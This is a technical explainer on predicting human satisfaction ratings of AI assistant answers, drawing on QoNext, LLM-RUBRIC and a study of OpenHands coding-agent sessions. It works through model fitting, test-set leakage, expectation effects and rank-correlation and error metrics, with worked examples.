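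Guo and colleagues assigned content and delivery independently. If people had judged the two separately, the correlation between content and delivery ratings should have been close to zero. Either slow delivery made the content seem worse, or bad content made the delivery seem slower. An imbalance in which of the 7,776 possible conditions were rated could also contribute to the correlation.

The correlation between content and responsiveness is below 0.47, which is too low for a single impression to have dominated all three scales. More likely, participants treated "overall impression" and "content quality" as nearly the same question. The 0.93 would then mean only that the two scales are almost interchangeable, not that content determines satisfaction.

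The correlations also depend on how much the researchers varied content and delivery. For example, if the overall score is the sum of a content part and an unrelated delivery part, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.5 points, their correlations with the total are 0.92 and 0.38, close to the published ones. If removing the absurd answers reduces the content part's standard deviation to 0.3, the correlations become 0.51 for content and 0.86 for delivery, even though raters value each part as before. QoNext includes both sensible answers and absurd ones, such as advice to criticise yourself daily, but every answer in it pauses for at least three seconds. The 0.93 for content is therefore specific to this set of answers, and delivery could have the higher correlation in a set of competent answers with more varied delivery.

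Studies of other kinds of text show that a rater's general impression is hard to separate from real differences in quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), human raters' scores for different traits of student essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. These correlations don't by themselves indicate bias, because good writers tend to be good at several things. For the same raters, the correlation that remained after a statistical correction was 0.00 to 0.26 with one method and 0.36 to 0.59 with another.

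In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people rated AI-written feedback for students on several qualities, and their scores for different qualities were correlated. A language model's scores were nearly uncorrelated for most pairs of qualities. The people may have let one impression influence several scores, or the model's scores may have failed to reflect real connections between the qualities.

QoNext offers a cleaner test than either study because it randomized the delivery. Anyone with the individual ratings could check whether answers with the same text got lower content scores when they appeared slowly. If they did, the delivery must be the cause.

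The responsiveness scale may have changed the overall ratings. Participants had to score speed and fluidity 54 times per session, so they soon knew that these mattered to the researchers. They also had little to do but watch the text appear, while ordinary users may look away or start on something else. Both would make delivery affect ratings more than it does in daily use. But the participants had no deadline and did not need the answers, which might make them more patient with pauses. Giving half of the participants only the overall scale would show how much the extra questions affect the overall ratings.

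### Expectations

A rating can also depend on what people believed about the assistant before they used it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 online workers in the United States. Each used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A landing page introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw a truthful page, another third saw one that described a better model than the one they were using, and the rest saw one that described a worse model.

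Before using the model, people given the flattering description rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for those given the unflattering one. The two groups' average ratings of its intelligence were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. Participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a job, and inventing funny phrases for sets of initials. Afterwards, the first group's opinion of the model had fallen and the second group's had risen, but Morabito and colleagues report that a smaller gap remained.

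Each step up in the actual model's tier raised the work's quality score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the model's description, from worse to truthful to better, raised it by 0.14, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The evidence for a lasting effect on opinions is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Morabito and colleagues tested the gap before use and the changes afterwards, but report no significance test for the gap that remained. Their description of the procedure also puts the first questionnaire before the landing page, while the rest of the paper puts it after. If the first order is right, the page cannot have caused the initial gap.

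The finding on task performance is imprecise as well. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the description, calculated from the published figures, runs from −0.1 to 0.4, so the effect could be almost as large as that of a model tier. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, though the human raters agreed with one another no better.

Morabito and colleagues also asked what predicted the change in opinion. Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted it, with standardised weights of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence, but task performance did not (−0.01 and 0.11). However, the same person reported both the expectations and the opinions about the same session, so a general impression could link them, as it could link QoNext's scales. Noise in the performance scores would also push the weights for task performance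 towards zero.

Expectations are unlikely to distort QoNext's comparisons between features. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and each participant saw a random mix of them, so nobody had reason to expect more of the fast ones. A participant who thinks highly of AI in general might score everything higher, but standardising removes that effect. Expectations are more likely to distort the results when people know which model they are rating. If a famous model also writes longer answers, a predictor with no feature for reputation may give too much weight to length. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations alongside the ratings. Hiding the name helps only if people can't recognise the model from its answers.

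## Fitting the predictor and testing it on unseen answers

Once every answer has feature values and a target, an analyst fits a model to some of the rated answers and tests it on the rest. The test matters more than the fit, because a flexible model can reproduce any ratings it was fitted to.

In QoNext, each row of data contains one condition (a particular answer at a particular speed with a particular pause) and its mean opinion score. Guo and colleagues judge predictions mainly by SRCC, which compares the order of the predicted and human scores and is 1 when the two orders match.

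### The model families in QoNext

The first version of QoNext compared linear regression with tree ensembles, boosting, support vector models and a neural network. The researchers trained most of these with AutoGluon, software that fits and tunes many types of model automatically.

A decision tree splits the training rows into groups using yes-or-no questions about the features, then predicts the average rating in each group. In the invented example from the first section, the correct answer was rated 4.5 without the pause and 3.7 with it, and the wrong answer was rated 2.1 and 1.5. A tree that splits only on correctness predicts 4.1 for both correct versions and 1.8 for both wrong ones. If it also splits on the pause, it reproduces all four ratings, including any noise in them. A random forest reduces this overfitting by fitting hundreds of trees to random samples of the rows and averaging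 their predictions.

Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x).$$

Here $F_{m-1}$ is the prediction so far, $h_m$ is the new tree, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, usually well below 1. For simplicity, we set $\eta$ to 1 and let each tree split the data only once. The first tree splits on correctness and leaves errors of +0.4, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.3. The second splits on the pause, adding 0.35 to the prediction when there is none and subtracting 0.35 when there is one. The predictions are now 4.45, 3.75, 2.15 and 1.45, the same as those of the linear regression.

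Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ and counts larger ones only by the excess, $\max(0, |y-\hat y|-\varepsilon)$, where $y$ is the actual rating and $\hat y$ the predicted one. Because it doesn't square the excess, one oddly rated condition affects the predictions less than it would under least squares. A neural network computes many weighted sums of the features, passes each through a nonlinear function, and combines the results with further weights, so it can represent curved relationships and interactions between features that a single weighted sum cannot.

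All the models performed similarly, with SRCCs between 0.76 and 0.79. Linear regression scored 0.784 and the best model 0.791. If the conditions were spread evenly over the questions, the test set held about 94 rows, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.86 around 0.79. The gap of 0.007 is therefore no reason to prefer the more complicated model.

### Why the choice of model made so little difference

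The five features allow only 144 combinations. Any model, however complex, predicts one rating for each combination, so it can't capture differences between answers that share the same labels. Linear regression computes these 144 ratings from five weights and a constant. A random forest or neural network is less constrained, but this helps only if the features interact strongly or have nonlinear effects. There were also only about six training rows per combination, too few to estimate a small interaction well.

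An SRCC of 0.79 is also easier to reach here than it may seem. Suppose half the conditions contain accurate answers, and people rate every one of these above every inaccurate one. A predictor that knows only the accuracy label, and puts all accurate conditions in one tie and all inaccurate ones in another, would then get an SRCC of

$$\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 0.87.$$

The real ratings overlap, so the label alone does worse than this. But much of the 0.79 may come from separating sensible answers from absurd ones, and a set of ordinary answers would include fewer absurd ones.

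### What the 2026 revision changed

The revised model reads the text of the answer. It builds its prediction in five steps:

1. It represents the content with a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A separate branch of the network handles output speed.
3. A gated interaction lets the effect of speed depend on the content. A gate is a number, typically between 0 and 1, that the network computes from its inputs and uses to turn another quantity up or down.
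4. A correction accounts for the pause.
5. A final formula combines these parts into one predicted score.

A simple formula with the same parts would be

$$\hat y = c + s + g\,m + p,$$

where $c$ is the contribution of the content, $s$ that of speed, $m$ the interaction, $g$ its gate and $p$ the pause correction. Imagine a good answer with $c = 4.4$ that appears slowly, so $s = -0.6$, with a pause that costs another 0.1. If $m = 0.5$ and the gate is nearly closed at 0.1, the prediction is 4.4 − 0.6 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 3.75. For a bad answer with $c = 1.8$ and the same delivery, the gate might open to 0.8, which gives 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.5. The slow speed now costs the good answer 0.55 points and the bad one only 0.2. This is plausible, since a reader who already dislikes an answer has few points left to take away.

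A separate branch for speed can reduce the risk that the network gives it too little weight. An embedding usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, while speed is a single number, so a plain network that takes in everything at once can rely too much on chance patterns in the embedding, especially with only 821 training rows.

The published scores are:

| Predictor | SRCC |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on the five features | 0.784 |
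| Best model of the first version | 0.791 |
| Plain network on text embeddings | 0.842 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.860 |
| Revised QoNext model | 0.898 |

If the test was sound, the embeddings captured differences between texts that the two content labels miss. The rise from 0.842 to 0.898 would also mean that the network's structure helps, beyond the information in the embeddings.

### GPT-4o had help

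An LLM judge needs no training on ratings, so it is a natural alternative to a fitted predictor. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text, the delivery settings and some examples of human ratings. They asked it to imagine 100 users and predict what share would give each score from 1 to 5. The predicted rating is the average score across the imagined users.

The prompt also instructed GPT-4o to base its score about 65% on content, 30% on output speed and 5% on pauses. Under the prompt's rules, major flaws in the content force the score down to 1 or 2 at any speed, a speed of 0.1 seconds per token can lower a good response's score to 2, and early pauses lower the score more than late ones. GPT-4o had to explain in each reply how it had balanced the three weights.

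The researchers gave GPT-4o weights for the relative importance of the features, which a predictor is supposed to learn, so the 0.860 doesn't measure how well GPT-4o understands users. GPT-4o still had to notice which answers were flawed, but this was probably easy when the flaw was advice to criticise yourself every day. If the researchers took the weights from an analysis of all the ratings, the prompt also contained information from the test rows. A second run without the weights would show how much they contributed.

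The comparison between GPT-4o and the revised model is also uncertain. With 108 test rows, rough 95% intervals run from 0.85 to 0.93 for the revised model and from 0.80 to 0.90 for GPT-4o. Both predicted the same conditions, so the overlap does not rule out a real difference. A proper test would resample the rows and compare the two predictors on each resample. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

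### Which rows belong in the test set

Rows held out for testing can contain answers that also appear in the training rows. QoNext has 1,020 rows but only 216 answers, so each answer appears in almost five rows on average, with different speeds and pauses. If an analyst splits the rows at random, nearly every answer in the test set will also be in the training set. This is a form of leakage, where information from the test set reaches the model during training.

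Suppose one text scores 4.5 at the fastest speed and 4.3 at the middle speed in the training rows, and its score at the slowest speed is in the test rows. A network with embeddings can predict that score by matching the text to its training rows and subtracting the usual penalty for slowness, even if it has learned nothing about what makes an answer good. The test would still be useful to a developer who wants to know how a known text would fare at another speed, but it would overstate how well the network predicts ratings of new answers, which is its usual purpose.

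The five original features are less vulnerable to leakage because they don't identify individual answers. Dozens of answers share the same accuracy and density labels. Leakage would therefore help the embedding models much more than the older ones and could account for part of their lead. GPT-4o did not train on the ratings, so leakage could also explain part of the revised model's lead over it.

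The first version avoided the problem by holding out whole questions. Guo and colleagues drew one question at random from each of the five topics and put every row for those five questions in the test set. The other 49 questions formed the training set. This is stricter than holding out individual answers, because a split by answer could put the padded version of the quantum explanation in the training set and the dense version in the test set. The model could then use people's opinion of the topic, learned from the padded version, to predict ratings of the dense one.

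However, five questions are a small sample, and one unusual question can shift the result. Cross-validation would give a more stable figure. The analyst divides the questions into groups, holds out each group once for testing, and trains a new model on the other groups each time.

For the revision, Guo and colleagues report 821 training rows, 91 validation rows and 108 test rows. Researchers use a validation set to choose settings, such as when to stop training, so that they can leave the test set unused until the end. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they kept rows with the same answer in the same set.

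The counts fit more than one explanation. The 108 test rows could come from five questions with about 22 rows each, slightly more than the average of 19, and the 91 validation rows are 10% of the remaining 912. This looks like the original split, with a random validation set taken from the training questions. But the 108 rows could also be two from each of the 54 questions, in which case every test question would also appear in training.

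The baseline figures also match those of the first version to three decimals, whereas models retrained and tested on a different split would almost certainly give different figures. The test set may still be the original five questions, which would make the comparison fair and the 0.898 a real result on new answers. Or Guo and colleagues may have copied the old baselines into the new table and tested the revised model on other rows. The rise from 0.79 to 0.898 would then reflect both a better model and a different, possibly easier test.

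The rating scale adds to the doubt. The first version describes scores rescaled to run from 0 to 5, and the revision describes a scale from 1 to 5. Rescaling doesn't change correlations, but it does change RMSE, the typical error in rating points. Narrowing the range from five points to four should reduce RMSE by a fifth, from 0.875 to 0.70 for the average of the original models. Both versions report the same RMSE figures, which suggests that one description of the scale is wrong or that the researchers did not recalculate the errors.

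The dataset is public (FlowerInSpring/QoNext), so anyone can group the rows by question, refit the linear regression and the revised model on the same folds, and see whether the gap remains. Until somebody does this, 0.79 is the better supported figure for new answers, and 0.898 may be too high.

Even a split by question doesn't test the predictor on new raters or another assistant's answers, because the same people rated the training and test conditions and GPT-4o wrote all the answers. The researchers also standardised each rater's scores using the mean and spread over all 54 questions, including the test questions. This leak is probably tiny, since five questions barely change a rater's average. Using only GPT-4o is a more serious problem, because a predictor that can detect its deliberately bad answers may not detect another assistant's unintended mistakes.

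### New speeds, new pauses and new raters

Guo and colleagues also tested their predictor on speeds and pauses that were not in the original grid. This test used 24 new raters and 96 dialogues, and the overall SRCC was 0.672.

The model families differ more on new settings than they did on the original test. Suppose text appears at 0.02 seconds per token, between the trained values of 0.01 and 0.05. A tree usually places its threshold halfway between known values, here at 0.03, so it makes the same prediction for 0.02 as for 0.01. Linear regression moves the prediction a quarter of the way towards the one for 0.05. At 0.2 seconds per token, twice the longest delay in the training data, neither model has any ratings to learn from. The tree repeats its prediction for 0.1, while the linear model extends its line and, at long enough delays, may predict a rating below the bottom of the scale.

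A drop from 0.79 to 0.67 is unsurprising when both the settings and the raters change. It could also come from noisier targets, if each dialogue got fewer ratings than the 15 or so averaged for each original target. With 96 data points, the 95% interval for 0.67 would be roughly 0.54 to 0.77, so the predictor almost certainly did better than chance and probably did worse than on the original grid.

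The overall correlation of 0.67 doesn't show how well the predictor estimates ratings at the new speeds. If the dialogues again mixed sensible and absurd answers, the predictor could reach that correlation largely by separating the two. A more direct test would be to have people rate the same text at several new speeds, then compare the predicted drop in rating with the actual one.

### Calibrating a language model to each judge

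QoNext predicts a group's average rating, while *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) predicts how satisfied a particular judge would be with a whole conversation, on a scale from 1 to 4. The conversations were about Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

They first ask a language model, GPT-3.5, nine questions about the conversation. One is about overall satisfaction, and the other eight cover naturalness, the use and quality of sources, redundancy, conciseness and efficiency. The features are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gives to every possible answer to each question, for instance 10% for a 2, 60% for a 3 and 30% for a 4.

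A small neural network then turns them into a prediction for judge $a$. Its first layer is

$$z = \sigma\big((W + W^a)\,x\big),$$

where $x$ holds the probabilities and a constant, $W$ contains weights shared by all judges, and $W^a$ contains adjustments for this judge. A second layer has the same form. The output is a probability for each of the judge's possible ratings, and the mean of that distribution is the predicted rating. One judge's adjustments can reflect a habit of giving 4s, another's a dislike of long replies. QoNext removes differences in how people use the scale before fitting, whereas this network learns them.

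For training, Hashemi and colleagues generated 250 conversations between simulated users and five versions of an assistant, covering 50 topics. Three judges from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings passed quality checks. The researchers first trained the network to predict the answers to all nine questions, then trained it further on overall satisfaction alone. In cross-validation, they kept all ratings of a conversation in the same fold, so the network never trained on any judge's ratings of a test conversation. Conversations on the same topic could still appear in both the training and test sets.

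The final test used 223 real conversations. Thirteen of the original judges talked to three of the assistants themselves and then rated the result.

| Prediction of satisfaction in real conversations | RMSE | PLCC |
|---|---|---|
| The average training rating, every time | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's expected rating | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same, calibrated to each judge | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, same weights for all judges | 0.601 | 0.198 |
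| All nine questions, calibrated to each judge | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| With the judge's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

Asking GPT-3.5 directly gave a larger error than predicting the same number for every conversation. Calibration and the additional questions both reduced the error. The predictor in the last row is impractical because a person must answer eight questions first. But it shows that the qualities those questions cover carry much of the information about satisfaction, and that GPT-3.5's ratings of them were inaccurate. GPT-3.5's raw answers correlated with the judges' at only 0.03 to 0.06 on redundancy, conciseness and efficiency, the qualities closest to information density.

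An automatic estimate of the percentage of factually correct sentences did little better than the calibrated single question, with a correlation of 0.216. The strong effect of accuracy that QoNext found therefore did not appear with this measure in ordinary technical help. The estimate may be poor, or the judges may have missed the errors.

The small errors in the table are hard to reconcile with the modest correlations. For any set of predictions with correlation $r$ to the actual ratings,

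$$\text{RMSE} \ge \text{SD}\,\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. The right-hand side is the error after the best possible stretching and shifting of the predictions, so the original predictions cannot beat it. In cross-validation on the synthetic conversations, always predicting the training average gave an RMSE of 0.82, which should be close to the SD. The full method's correlation there was 0.401, so its RMSE should be at least 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues report 0.396. The calibrated single question does fit the formula: its correlation of 0.198 implies an error of at least 0.80, and the reported one is 0.801.

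The researchers conclude from the errors that the method explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 would mean it explains 12 to 16%. They may have calculated the error and the correlation on different sets of ratings, or one of the figures may be wrong.

The test also doesn't measure how well the network predicts the ratings of a judge who wasn't in its training data. The network has no adjustments $W^a$ for such a judge, and the version without them had a correlation of only 0.198. A developer would have to collect some ratings from every new user, or average the predicted ratings of the known judges.

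### Predicting satisfaction with coding agents

Ratings from people doing their own work are harder to predict. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and changes software. After each piece of work, the interface prompted the user to rate the agent from one to five stars. Users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, or about 5%. The researchers averaged the ratings within each session, and the mean across rated sessions was 4.07.

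The predictor used 15 features. Six came directly from the session log: the number of messages from the user, and whether the session included each of five actions in the version-control program git, such as saving changes or sending them to a shared repository. A language model labelled the other nine from the user's messages: the type of task, the user's mood, and seven possible failings of the agent, such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little.

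The predictor's input therefore includes the user's reactions. A complaint in the fifth message is strong evidence about the star rating that follows, but it is not a property of the agent's work. A developer could use this predictor to fill in missing ratings after a session, but not to choose between two answers before a user sees them.

Even so, the correlations were low. In five-fold cross-validation, a random forest reached 0.29, boosting 0.27 and logistic regression 0.24. Three language models that were given the whole session did somewhat worse, with Claude 4 at 0.23, o3 at 0.22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14. The language models also predicted ratings that were too low, and o3 rarely predicted five stars. Their mean squared errors ranged from 2.04 to 2.52, compared with 1.39 to 1.44 for the fitted models.

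Logistic regression had a mean squared error of 1.39 and a correlation of 0.24, so by the inequality above, the variance of the ratings is at most 1.39 / (1 − 0.24²) ≈ 1.48. Predicting the average rating for every session would have an error of about that size. The fitted models were therefore only slightly better than this constant prediction, and the language models were clearly worse than it. Rescaling the language models' scores would remove most of their disadvantage in error but would leave their correlations unchanged.

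Several differences likely explain the gap between 0.29 and QoNext's 0.79. Each session has one user's rating instead of an average over 15 people, and most ratings are high, so there is less to predict. The tasks also vary far more than 54 fixed questions, and nobody deliberately added absurd failures. The lower figure is probably closer to what a developer should expect for individual ratings in real use, though it could differ a lot with other features and another kind of assistant.

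Leakage is possible here too, because Chen, Malhotra and colleagues do not say whether they kept each user's sessions in one fold. They report nearly 1,000 raters, of whom 12.75% rated more than one session. The other 87% rated once each and account for about 870 of the 1,747 ratings, so about half the ratings come from repeat raters. If a repeat rater's task types and pattern of git actions are distinctive, a forest trained on some of their sessions can partly predict how generously they rate the others. This effect is probably small because the 15 features are coarse.

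A weak predictor can still be useful for comparing two versions of an agent. For each version, the researchers estimate average satisfaction as

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average actual rating, the two $\bar f$ terms are the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions, and $\lambda$ controls how much the predictions count. If the rated sessions happen to look better than the unrated ones, the formula lowers the estimate. The predictions may be too high or too low without biasing the result, because the same error enters both averages and cancels out. This requires that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, and here rated sessions contained noticeably more messages from the user.

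The researchers report that this method narrowed their confidence intervals by 39.5% on average across four comparisons. That is far more than their predictor should allow. Even with unlimited unrated sessions, a predictor with correlation $r$ can multiply the width of an interval by no less than

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

For $r = 0.29$ this is 0.957, so the interval shrinks by about 4%. In the comparison between showing users the agent's plan and not showing it, the interval shrank by 69%, which would require a correlation of 0.95.

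One possible explanation is that the forest was trained on the same rated sessions used in the formula. A forest fits its training data much more closely than new data, so its predictions would look far more accurate than they are. The researchers say they used one shared model for all four comparisons and do not mention excluding those sessions from its training. The intervals would also be narrower if the new method used more rated sessions than the ordinary comparison.

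Two of the findings depend on this. With human ratings alone, the 95% interval for the benefit of showing the plan ran from −0.3% to 10.9%, and the interval for Claude 4 Sonnet's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from −4.0% to 11.8%. Both intervals include zero until the predictions are added. The researchers could remove the doubt about training by cross-fitting, which means predicting each rated session with a forest that was not trained on it, and then recomputing the intervals.

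## Scoring predictions with rank correlation and error

A predictor can put answers in the wrong order, or order them correctly and still miss their ratings by a point or more. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations (SRCC and KRCC) depend only on the order. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the size of the errors in rating points. Pearson's linear correlation (PLCC) depends on the distances between scores, but adding the same number to every prediction, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it.

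### Four scores for the same five answers

Suppose people and a predictor give five answers the following scores, with rank 1 for the lowest.

| Answer | Human score | Predicted score | Human rank | Predicted rank | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | +1.3 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 | +0.4 |
| C | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | −0.1 |
| D | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 | −0.9 |
| E | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5 | 5 | −1.0 |

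The usual formula for SRCC, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*, is

$$\text{SRCC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$. Only A and B are out of place, by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the SRCC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

KRCC looks at pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if the predictor puts the two answers in the same order as people do, and discordant if it reverses them. With $P$ concordant and $Q$ discordant pairs,

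$$\text{KRCC} = \frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2},$$

which is equivalent to the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*. Five answers make ten pairs, and only A and B are reversed, so the KRCC is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + KRCC)/2, here 90%.

PLCC uses the scores themselves. With $y_i$ for the human scores, $p_i$ for the predictions and bars for their means, the formula, which textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Product moment correlation* give, is

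$$\text{PLCC} = \frac{\sum (p_i-\bar p)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The example gives 2.824 / √(1.052 × 8.248) = 0.96.

RMSE, which the telecommunication standard ITU's *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020) lists as the absolute prediction error, is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (p_i-y_i)^2}.$$

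The squared errors add up to 3.67, so the RMSE is √(3.67/5) = 0.86.

KRCC usually comes out lower than SRCC on the same data, so a KRCC of 0.80 is not a worse result than an SRCC of 0.90. If the predictions and ratings are jointly normal with a PLCC of $\rho$, the SRCC in a large sample is about $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$ and the KRCC is about $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. For example, a PLCC of 0.9 corresponds to an SRCC of about 0.89 and a KRCC of about 0.71.

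All three correlations in the example look excellent, but the predictions range only from 2.4 to 3.6, while the human scores range from 1.2 to 4.6. A developer who used these predictions to block answers rated below 2.2 would block none, although people rated two of the five answers below 2.2.

The squared RMSE splits into three parts that show what went wrong:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\bar p-\bar y)^2 + (s_p - r s_y)^2 + (1-r^2)\,s_y^2.$$

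Here $r$ is the PLCC, and $s_p$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the human scores. In the example, the parts are 0.004 + 0.597 + 0.133 = 0.734. The 0.004 arises because the predictions are slightly too low on average, and the 0.597 because their range is too narrow. Only the 0.133 would remain after the best straight-line correction, which here is to multiply each prediction by 2.68 and subtract 4.93. This correction lowers the RMSE to 0.37 without changing the correlations. The ITU standard also covers such calibration, with both straight lines and third-order curves. An analyst should fit the correction on answers outside the test set, since a correction fitted to the test answers will look better than it is.

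### Phi-4 and the constant prediction

Guo and colleagues also tried Phi-4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, as a judge of the QoNext conditions. Its SRCC was 0.747, close to the 0.79 of the original fitted models, but its RMSE was 1.265, which is large on a 1-to-5 scale.

A natural yardstick is to predict the mean rating for every condition. The RMSE of this constant prediction is the standard deviation of the human scores, $s_y$. The results of another predictor on the same table put a limit on it. The plain network on text embeddings had a PLCC of 0.840 and an RMSE of 0.579, and since the last part of the squared error cannot exceed the whole,

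$$s_y \le \frac{0.579}{\sqrt{1-0.840^2}} \approx 1.07.$$

The constant prediction would therefore have an RMSE of at most 1.07 points. Phi-4's was higher, but its ranking still contains information that a constant lacks. If Phi-4's PLCC was also about 0.75, more than two thirds of its squared error came from a wrong average or a wrong spread, and a straight-line correction could reduce its RMSE to about 0.71. Fitting that correction would require some human ratings, but so would estimating the mean for the constant prediction.

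The correlations are no help in this comparison. A constant puts the answers in no order and has a standard deviation of zero, so the formulas divide zero by zero. Analysts often report

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{s_y^2}$$

instead, which is 0 for the constant prediction, 1 for a perfect one, and −0.4 or lower for Phi-4. It equals the square of the PLCC only when no straight-line correction would improve the predictions. In the five-answer example, $R^2$ is 0.56 and the squared PLCC is 0.92, so anyone who reads "variance explained" in a paper needs to know which of the two the authors computed.

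### How far a yes-or-no feature gets

In QoNext, a perfect accuracy label alone could reach an SRCC of 0.87, but this value depends on how SRCC treats ties. Answers with the same prediction each get the average of the ranks they occupy, called a midrank, and the SRCC is the PLCC of the resulting ranks, as SOWISO's course page *Association and Correlation* explains. The short formula with $d_i^2$ is exact only when there are no ties.

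Take $n$ answers and a label that separates the better half from the worse half without a single mistake. The human ranks run from 1 to $n$ and have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(n^2-1)/12}$. The predicted ranks have just two values, one $n/4$ below the overall mean and one $n/4$ above it, so their standard deviation is $n/4$. Within each half, the human ranks also average $n/4$ below or above the mean, which makes the covariance $n^2/16$. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

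$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{n^2/16}{\frac{n}{4}\sqrt{\frac{n^2-1}{12}}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 0.866.$$

The label does not rank answers within either half. If people rated every accurate answer above every inaccurate one, it would still score higher than the best original QoNext model (0.791) and the plain network on text embeddings (0.842).

If a judge separates the halves perfectly but orders the answers within each half at random instead of leaving ties, the covariance stays the same on average. But the predicted ranks now have the same standard deviation as the human ones, so the expected SRCC falls to (1/16)/(1/12) = 0.75, almost exactly Phi-4's score. Phi-4 may have worked differently, since a judge that makes some mistakes between the halves but orders answers fairly well within them can get the same score. An SRCC for accurate answers alone would distinguish the two cases.

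The limit also depends on how many answers fall on each side. If a share $a$ of them is bad and the label catches every one, the SRCC is

$$\sqrt{3a(1-a)}.$$

When 10% of the answers are bad, the SRCC is 0.52. The label is as reliable as before, but most pairs are now two good answers, which the label can't rank. An SRCC from a test set that is half absurd advice therefore can't be compared with one from ordinary chats.

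PLCC has a similar weakness, because it depends on how much the ratings vary between conditions. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor typically misses by 0.5 points. If the conditions' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, its PLCC is √(1 − 0.25/1.44) = 0.91. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the same error gives a PLCC of only 0.55. R. A. Fisher described the problem a century ago in a textbook chapter reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology. He wrote that if an experimenter picked only fathers 63 and 72 inches tall and compared their heights with their daughters', the correlation would be "almost meaningless", because it would depend largely on which heights the experimenter chose to contrast. QoNext's two levels of accuracy are a contrast of this kind.

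Ties affect KRCC even more, because statisticians have several ways of handling them. Kendall's original version, tau-a, counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong but keeps it in the denominator. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes a version called tau-b by default:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}},$$

where $T$ counts the pairs tied only in the predictions and $U$ those tied only in the human scores. With the perfect yes-or-no label and many answers, about half of all pairs are concordant and the other half are tied in the predictions. Tau-a is then 0.50 and tau-b is 0.5/√(0.5 × 1) = 0.71. SciPy also offers tau-c, which adjusts for the number of distinct values, and which gives this label a perfect 1.00. A published KRCC for a predictor with many ties means little unless the authors name the version.

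### Three speeds and an SRCC of 0.921

The branch of the revised QoNext model that handles output speed has an SRCC of 0.921 in every variant that Guo and colleagues tested. This is expected because the branch receives one of three speeds, so it can produce only three different outputs. Every variant that scores the fastest speed highest and the slowest lowest produces the same ranking with the same ties. For example, a variant that predicts 4.5, 3.5 and 2 would have the same SRCC as one that predicts 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0.

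For $k$ equal groups in perfect order, the SRCC is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{k^2}},$$

because ties within the groups remove $1/k^2$ of the variance of the ranks. Two groups give the 0.866 from before, and three give 0.943. The branch is close to this limit, so its target must depend on almost nothing but speed.

The branch's score of 0.921 is hard to reconcile with the original models' best SRCC of 0.724 on the responsiveness ratings of individual conditions, since those models used speed along with four other features. Guo and colleagues may have scored the branch on different rows or against a different target, such as one averaged over contents and pauses. In either case, 0.921 is evidence that people prefer faster text, but not that the branch has learned by how many points a slower speed lowers the rating.

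### RMSE and the rating scale

RMSE is measured in rating points, so it depends on the rating scale. Converting the five-answer example from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies every error by 25 and raises the RMSE from 0.86 to 21, even though the predictions are just as good.

In the QoNext results, one of the original models, an ensemble, has a PLCC of 0.835 and an RMSE of 0.850. The plain network on text embeddings has almost the same PLCC, 0.840, but an RMSE of 0.579. The discrepancy over the rating scale could account for a drop in RMSE to 0.68, and poorer calibration or a different test set could account for the rest. Either way, the 0.27-point drop does not measure how much reading the text helps.

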